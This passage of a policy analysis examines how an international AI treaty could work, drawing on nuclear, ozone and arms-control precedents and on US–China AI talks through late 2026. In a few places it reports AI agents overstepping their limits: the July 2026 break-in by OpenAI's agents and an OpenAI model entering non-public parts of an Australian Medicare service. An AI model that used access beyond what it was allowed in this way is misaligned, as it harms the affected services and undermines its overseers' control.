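Security guarantees have a worse record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The 1994 memorandum did not oblige the United States and Britain to defend Ukraine, and they sent weapons and money but no troops. A country that gave up an AI programme to join a treaty would probably want a pact that committed others to defend it, which great powers rarely offer.

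The last inducement is a say in how the treaty works, but the MIRI draft offers little. Members could attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI. Since the council acts only by consensus, each new state on it could block decisions, which would give the United States and China a reason to keep the council small.

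### How well states kept the nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined several of these inducements. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that already had the weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties.

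The promise not to acquire weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up fairly well. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty is only part of the reason there aren't more, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection or decided that a bomb wasn't worth building.

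The nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain less well. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons and China is building more. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Partly out of frustration, 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

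Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also had drawbacks. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, even though it had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could conclude that a sufficiently important country can get the treaty's benefits without joining.

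MIRI's draft would avoid the first of these grievances, because the United States and China would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. But they would still own most of the world's chips and hold the only votes. Rewarding countries with chips could also shorten their breakout time, much as civilian reactors helped some countries move towards a nuclear bomb.

### Penalties for a state that breaks the rules

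The MIRI draft describes a series of responses to a suspected violation.

1. A member raises its concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation isn't good enough, the council can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
3. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
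4. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

A state that attacks as the last step must publish its reasons, say what it is targeting and state what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell out these rules because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

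The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe where it would matter most. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre under the treaty, China would be unlikely to accept the attack as legitimate enforcement. Any single member may attack, which risks the unilateralist's curse, and the United States or China could later block a council finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Most disputes would presumably end in sanctions, which have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 cases from the twentieth century and judged that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34% of them. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 cases that an earlier version of their list counted as successes and accepted only five. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* combined 37 studies from 1985 to 2018 and found no consensus on how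 trade ties, previous relations or the length of the sanctions affect whether they work.

These figures may understate the value of threats, since a threat that works never leads to sanctions and so isn't counted. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would put up with a lot of economic pain. North Korea, which wanted much less, kept its nuclear programme despite years of UN sanctions.

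### Making it expensive to stay out

Penalties can also apply to countries that never joined. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreed to stop buying these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed to stop importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

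Trade restrictions change a country's choice in the earlier example of 200 countries that share a polluted sea, where cleaning up leaves a country worse off by 3. Suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other, and each lost trading partner leaves a country worse off by 0.05. When there are 100 members, a country that joins gains 100 partners and loses 99, so it stays out. When there are 130, it gains 130 partners and loses 69. The net gain of 61 partners is worth 3.05, so the country is better off joining, and the advantage grows with each new member. Trade restrictions can therefore make every country want to join a treaty that none would join otherwise, but only after enough countries have joined.

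The Montreal Protocol won over developing countries partly with money. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every other UN member eventually followed. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, reports that the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Trade restrictions contributed to this, and companies also found substitutes at a reasonable cost. Some factories still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell once this became public.

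William Nordhaus, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, generalised the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his proposal, countries that agree on a minimum carbon price put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The penalty doesn't have to involve the polluting product, so it can work even for carbon emissions, which come from nearly every industry. Members also keep trading with everyone. If an outsider in the example above lost 0.05 for each member that taxed its exports, and members lost nothing, joining would be worthwhile once the club had 61 members instead of 130. In Nordhaus's model, a club without penalties was stable only if it cut emissions very little, but small tariffs could hold together a large club that made deep cuts.

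In practice, tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, and countries outside the agreement may retaliate. Nordhaus recognised that his plan would require changes to international trade law.

For AI, the natural penalty is to withhold chips. This could work with far fewer members than a climate club needs, because a handful of countries control the supply. It would put strong pressure on a country like India or Brazil, less on China, which makes some of its own chips, and almost none on the United States. An AI agreement could also tolerate less cheating than the ozone agreement, because the ozone layer could recover while a few factories broke the rules.

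### Whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in *PNAS* in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, was the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

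The review covered 53 treaties. The counts in the table come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. A treaty counts as having enforcement if it provides for penalties, such as fines or expulsion.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable progress towards the treaty's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

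Some treaties may even have done harm. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. The authors suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them for breaking the rules.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say that enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better. Treaties' effects were largest in studies that measured from signing, while studies that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier thinks the attention and contact that come with negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation.

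The review gives only weak grounds for pessimism about an AI treaty, which would be mainly about security, because its finding on enforcement rests on very little evidence. Outside trade and finance, only two of the treaties had any enforcement, and both were environmental, so the review can't show whether penalties would make a security treaty work. It also left out bilateral treaties, including the START agreements and most other US–Soviet arms control, which are the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

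All studies of this kind can overstate a treaty's effect, because countries choose which treaties to join and those that join may have been planning to behave well anyway. The political scientist Jana von Stein made this criticism of an earlier study in 2005. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and still change what they do. Studies can also understate a treaty's effect, because governments tend to write treaties about problems that are hard to solve. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes how such difficulties have led some scholars to use experiments instead, but researchers cannot randomly assign countries to an arms treaty.

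An average can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. The review is probably most useful as a warning against a treaty that relies only on reports and declarations. Nautilus reports that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country that leaves loses benefits it enjoys every day. Access to chips and AI services could give members of an AI treaty a similar reason to stay.

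### Trading chips for safety

The best-known proposal for a bargain with China is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls on chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The idea already caused trouble at the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted.

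Singer thinks the United States should reject the trade now, as it did then. China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons, and the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, so the United States might be giving something up for what China already has reason to do. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, expects China to use American interest in talks to win concessions that would help it catch up. He wants tighter controls alongside the talks, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. Anthropic also supports tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate.

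Detection could also come too late. China could keep the chips after breaking its promise. With enough of them, it could finish a large training run in days, while the United States might need months to discover that a company had ignored a safety commitment.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby takes the opposite view. After visiting China, he argued that the controls had failed and that the two countries needed to talk seriously about safety, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and says the United States should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, adds that Chinese officials will be less willing to discuss safety with a government that is openly trying to hold their companies back.

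AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the export controls have slowed China's progress but will only delay its catching up. If that is right, the controls will be worth less as a concession every year, so the United States should make the trade Mallaby proposes while China still wants the chips.

It isn't clear how much China now wants high-end American chips. In December 2025, Trump announced that American companies could sell them to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. He asked for no safety commitments. Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). The following September, the licensed chips were still not reaching China, and the two governments had signed nothing on AI guardrails (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced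 nothing. Round two*, 2026). The dispute over chips was still open after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). To get a serious commitment, the United States might have to offer better chips or the machines to make them, which would be riskier.

A third group would keep safety and chips separate. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), proposes that each country improve its own safety measures in parallel and share what it learns. For instance, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving to a rival. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and add that the United States shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. This is the easiest option to start because neither side has to trust the other. But it only produces measures that each country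 would take alone, which probably don't include a limit on frontier training.

The case against trading chips for Chinese safety commitments is strong if China offers only general promises, but weaker if it offers limits that inspectors can check, because the chips could then go to monitored data centres. The United States could also rent computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips, and cut it off if China broke the agreement. The November 2026 export rule, which targets such rentals, would have to change first.

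### What middle powers can do

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have few frontier AI companies, but the world's chipmakers depend on them. These countries are home to ASML, TSMC, the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, and Japanese suppliers of essential chemicals and equipment. If their governments acted together, they could stop most of the supply of new AI chips. They could slow frontier development but not halt it, because they could do little about the millions of chips already installed.

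So far they have mostly used this leverage at the request of the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more equipment. Using it against the United States would be much harder, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence.

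China can retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order about seven weeks after issuing it.

Middle powers have started treaties without the great powers before. Canada led the negotiations that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. The ban was useful without them because each member stopped laying its own mines. An AI treaty among middle powers would remove much less of the danger, since its members train few of the most capable models. The landmine ban also weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave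 because they felt threatened by Russia.

A smaller coalition could still do some of the groundwork by testing inspection methods on its members' own data centres and agreeing on terms for admitting others. Its members could also require safety audits for access to their markets. The European Union alone has about 450 million people, and few AI companies would want to lose them as customers. But, like the EU AI Act, this requirement would mostly not cover models kept for internal research.

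Middle powers may have more influence over the terms of a US–China agreement than over whether one happens. The United States and China could not track new chips without help from Taiwan and South Korea, or control the machines that make them without help from the Netherlands and Japan. Those governments could ask for seats on the council in return. Taiwan, which many countries do not recognise as a state, never became a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty under its present status, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest including Taiwan in an AI agreement in the same way, with inspections of its chip factories.

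## How negotiations begin and how long agreements take

The most common practical objection to an AI treaty is that it would come too late. Negotiators have sometimes spent decades on one arms treaty, while the abilities of AI agents double in months. This history partly supports the objection, but governments spent most of those years unwilling to agree, and they often finished the text quickly once they were willing.

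### The timetables of five treaties

The table measures time from the first government proposal for the kind of limit the treaty eventually set. For the Partial Test Ban Treaty, that was India's call in April 1954 for a halt to nuclear tests. The last column measures from the start of the talks that produced the final text, and dating that start is partly a matter of judgement.

| Treaty | First proposal | Signed | In force | Total time | Final bargaining before signature |
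|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 years 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5 years 9 months | 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 25 years 1 month | 8 years 9 months |
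| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year 10 months | 11 months |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was the quickest treaty in the table to negotiate, but its drafters could reuse many definitions and inspection methods from the treaty it replaced, the 1991 START treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate. The next quickest treaty took nearly six years.

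The wait between signature and entry into force ranged from two months to more than four years. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days. The 1996 nuclear test ban is still not in force because 44 named countries have to ratify it and several have refused. Drafters can avoid this problem by requiring few ratifications, as Miotti's proposed AI treaty does. Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, within their existing powers, while their legislatures consider it.

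### What made some of them quick

Talks on nuclear testing stalled for years over inspections. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned all other tests, which each side could detect from outside its rival's territory. They then finished the text in ten days. This left a large gap, because both countries went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests underground after signing.

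Political will had also changed after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. On June 10, 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty eight weeks later.

Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly for different reasons. They already had the Vienna Convention and an established working group. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger easy to picture. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, publicly supported international limits in 1986. The first version was also modest. It required members to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s and gave them a procedure for tightening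 the limits later.

New START had only two parties, who had been inspecting each other's missiles since the 1990s. They also had a deadline, because the old treaty expired in December 2009, but they missed it by four months.

Negotiators of the slow treaties mostly had to wait for a political change. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons, which delayed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted them. That change probably did more to advance the Chemical Weapons Convention than the previous 15 years of drafting.

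Judging by these cases, a quick AI agreement would have few parties, begin with modest limits and cover something governments can already observe. A cap on the largest training runs fits this description best, since other countries can see very large data centres from space. But like the test ban, it would not cover less visible activity. Work on small clusters and research would continue, and both would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

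### The Baruch Plan

Making a proposal early doesn't guarantee an agreement. On June 14, 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to a new UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards. It could inspect any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

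The Soviet Union answered five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which every country would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy its stock, and the controls would come afterwards. Since only the United States had any bombs, each government was in effect asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto and did not want foreign inspectors. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council.

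Both governments kept working on weapons during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

The closest AI parallel to the Baruch Plan would be an agreement that let the United States keep its lead until inspectors had finished checking China. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by imposing the same training limit on both countries at once. It also lets either country block decisions, which would have met the Soviet objection to losing the veto but weakens enforcement. In Gan's model, a follower who secretly keeps working during the talks can catch up with a leader who has stopped, which suggests another reason to be careful about the order of steps.

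### US–China talks from Geneva to Washington

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024, ended with separate summaries and no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was sensible and required little of either side, but it included no way to verify compliance.

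The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy. After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of what it would cover. Bessent said the talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors might start within four to eight weeks.

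Press reports put the first session of the U.S.-China AI talks about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, more than twice Bessent's longer estimate. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that the two teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. On September 24, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the first session as having just taken place.

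Chinese experts had warned against expecting too much. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested narrow projects, including a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges to be reciprocal and said China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Neither spoke for the government, but the next agreement followed Xiao's suggestion quite closely.

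Trump and Xi reached that agreement in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they only agreed "on the establishment" of it. The Chinese text also still calls the technology AI, but according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence".

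The difference in names could matter if the talks ever produce limits. One government might read a limit on "superintelligence" as covering all AI, and the other as covering only systems that surpass humans. For now the difference is harmless, and it probably reflects Trump's taste in words more than a disagreement about policy.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That would be valuable because the talks can easily lapse, as they did for two years after Geneva.

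### The incident channel

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, public documents still did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China incident channel, which incidents each side had to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

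The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Cold War hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line began operating that August. The agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, with a radio link as a backup, but did not list the events that each side had to report. In 1971, the two countries agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel can therefore be useful before governments agree on what they must report through it, but until they do, each is free to stay silent.

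A government can also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would probably work better if technical staff ran and regularly tested it, because politicians may see a conversation during a crisis as a concession.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

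In October, officials were reportedly discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

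Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they were both very interested in superintelligence and thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

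Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing this commitment in several ways. He first applied it to "any military decisions", but later in the interview he said only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered an attack would violate the first version but not the second.

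According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting mentions a pledge of more cooperation on AI and an intention to develop an action plan for relations in general, but no guardrails and no rule about military decisions. The leaders may well have discussed both, but only one side has described a promise, and only in a television interview, so it commits the other side to very little.

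| Meeting | What governments put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries of an exchange of views | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: the two countries will set up an AI dialogue | Bessent: the talks will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
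| Washington, September 2026 | Both: a dialogue and a channel for incidents | Trump: he is reluctant to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: more cooperation on AI | Trump: minimum guardrails would be good. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

Nothing in the middle column limits what anyone may build. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said after the September summit that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes her and other analysts who expected only modest steps.

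As of early December, the two leaders plan to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unresolved issue for that meeting is trade. The tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November chip restrictions. AI safety could easily get little attention or be traded for tariff concessions.

### The wider forums

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections in February 2026, 17 months after the initial agreement. The panel summarises evidence each year without recommending policies, and its mandate leaves out military AI.

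The UN can't impose rules on the United States or China, but Wilkinson and colleagues think its dialogue could let governments discuss draft terms informally before they have to take official positions. An agreed summary of the evidence could also help, because governments that disagree about the danger have little reason to accept the same limit.

Progress on autonomous weapons has been slower still. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, which seems somewhat inconsistent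 with Bessent's firm account of Shenzhen. The Geneva forum works by consensus, so any country can delay the others. Two governments could move much faster by themselves, but their rules would not bind anyone else.

### How a crisis can open negotiations

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. By September 26, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly. It came into force on October 27, six months after the explosion. The drafters started from guidelines the agency had published the year before, and only three countries had to join for the convention to take effect.

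Rules on how to run reactors took far longer to agree than rules on warning other countries about accidents. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, more than ten years after the Chernobyl accident. Governments can quickly agree to warn their neighbours after a shock, but they are much more resistant to changing a profitable or strategic industry. The US–China talks have followed the same pattern so far, producing an agreement on incident alerts but none on AI development.

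Wilkinson and colleagues explain why a crisis can help at all. It draws attention to a cost that leaders had been able to ignore, and it temporarily gives a few officials enough authority to get past the usual objections. The opening closes as attention moves on and interest groups regain their influence. They expect an AI crisis to be most productive under these conditions:

- The harm is undeniable, such as deaths or the failure of essential services.
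- All the major powers suffer in similar ways, so none can treat the event as a rival's problem.
- The experts involved already have the public's trust.
- Institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

The 2008 financial crisis met all four. Banks failed in every major economy, officials understood how the losses spread, and central banks and the G20 were already in place. The crisis led to substantial new rules, but developing countries, which also suffered from it, had little say in them. COVID-19 was at least as urgent and affected everyone, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic left few lasting arrangements for handling the next global threat.

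By these standards, the AI incidents of 2026 were weak triggers. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was alarming, but nobody is known to have died and the harm was not shared equally. China could reasonably see the break-in as an American company's failure. Cybersecurity experts have established authority and international contacts, which helped them investigate, but experts on loss of control over AI have much less of either.

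The July incident probably influenced politics. It came before the employees' letter, the companies' support for a slower pace and the September agreement on an incident channel. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start the dialogue, so the incident didn't cause the whole process.

A larger crisis could also make cooperation harder. Suppose an AI agent developed in California disabled part of China's power grid. Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident, and an American denial would sound the same either way. They might respond by speeding up their own AI programme. Some of the disasters people fear would also leave no one alive to negotiate. Waiting for a disaster is therefore a poor plan, even for people who expect that governments won't reach an agreement without one.

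### What governments can prepare

Governments can draft an agreement before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafts that settle the scope, the main obligations and the basic approach to enforcement, with separate parts that officials can add to suit the crisis. A government could help write a draft without promising to sign it. MIRI's draft treaty is one possible starting point, although its limits are far stricter than anything either government has discussed.

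The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol, is a mixed precedent for drafting a treaty text in advance. A draft led by the United States was ready for years before countries were willing to adopt it. Having the draft made the last stage faster, but it still took seven years from the first proposals in 2009 to get enough political support.

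Inspection tools may take longer to develop than agreements take to negotiate. Secure counters built into chips may not be in wide use until the 2030s, and diplomacy can do little to speed that up, so a government that might want them then has to fund the research now. Meanwhile, the two countries could test cruder monitoring at a few ordinary commercial sites without agreeing to any limit.

An existing inspectorate can move quickly. On August 21, 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors arrived on October 1, less than six weeks after the attack. A month later Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable. The convention and the organisation behind it had taken decades to negotiate and build, but both already existed. Later attacks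 showed that Syria's declaration had been incomplete.

Officials could also agree on trigger conditions, meaning events that automatically start a response. Under existing international banking rules, for example, a bank whose score for size and importance passes a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. For AI, two governments might agree that if an agent acts outside its developer's control for more than 24 hours, the developer's government must alert the other within six hours. Both would then suspend training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for 30 days while experts investigated. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted long enough to meet this condition.

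Such a trigger depends on companies telling their own governments what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, so its officials could not have reported it over a hotline before then. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports is also far too long for a six-hour alert. Domestic reporting laws and the international channel therefore need matching deadlines.

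Someone also needs the authority to act on an alert. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to have formal, funded roles in a crisis, and governments to define emergency powers in advance under democratic control. In the United States, this would mean giving an official clear authority to stop a training run, which none has now.

### Whether diplomacy is too slow

The table below assumes that serious talks on an AI agreement begin in January 2027 and proceed at the pace of an earlier treaty. It also assumes that task complexity keeps doubling every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues report, except in the last column, which assumes four months.

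| Pace | In force | Growth in task complexity, 7-month doubling | Growth, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl notification convention | July 2027 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| New START | November 2028 | 9 times | 45 times |
| Montreal Protocol | October 2032 | About 900 times | Over 100,000 times |

The figures for 2032 are only illustrative, because no one knows whether either trend will last that long. But they show that a treaty negotiated at the usual speed would have to deal with AI very different from the systems its drafters had in mind. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement would arrive in 2038.

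Forecasts of when AI will gain the most dangerous abilities vary widely. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a company's target and may slip, but an agreement that moved as fast as New START would come into force eight months after that date. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Many of those researchers would probably choose earlier dates now. If the 2047 date is right, there would be time for an agreement that took as long as any treaty in the first table except the Chemical Weapons Convention.

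The objection is therefore strong against a comprehensive treaty negotiated from scratch, if the short forecasts are right, but much weaker against a narrow agreement between two countries. It also doesn't show that acting alone would work better. If the US paused alone, it could lose its lead well before talks at the pace of New START had finished. Sabotage could begin sooner, but the delay it would bring is uncertain, and it might end the talks.

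People who favour negotiation reply that a long process is a reason to begin now. If an agreement takes two years, a government that waits a year for clearer evidence gets it in three. Starting also commits a government to little, since it can draft treaty text and test inspections while keeping its export controls and strengthening its own laws. This argument is persuasive as long as the talks don't become an excuse for doing nothing else. A country that is behind has a reason to keep its rival talking, and legislators may put off a domestic law because a treaty seems to be coming.

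An interim limit would reduce that danger. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban and stopped testing during the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, before any treaty was signed, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. An AI moratorium could fail in the same way, and the side that had secretly prepared would gain the most. But the 1958 moratorium did stop the three countries' tests for almost three years.

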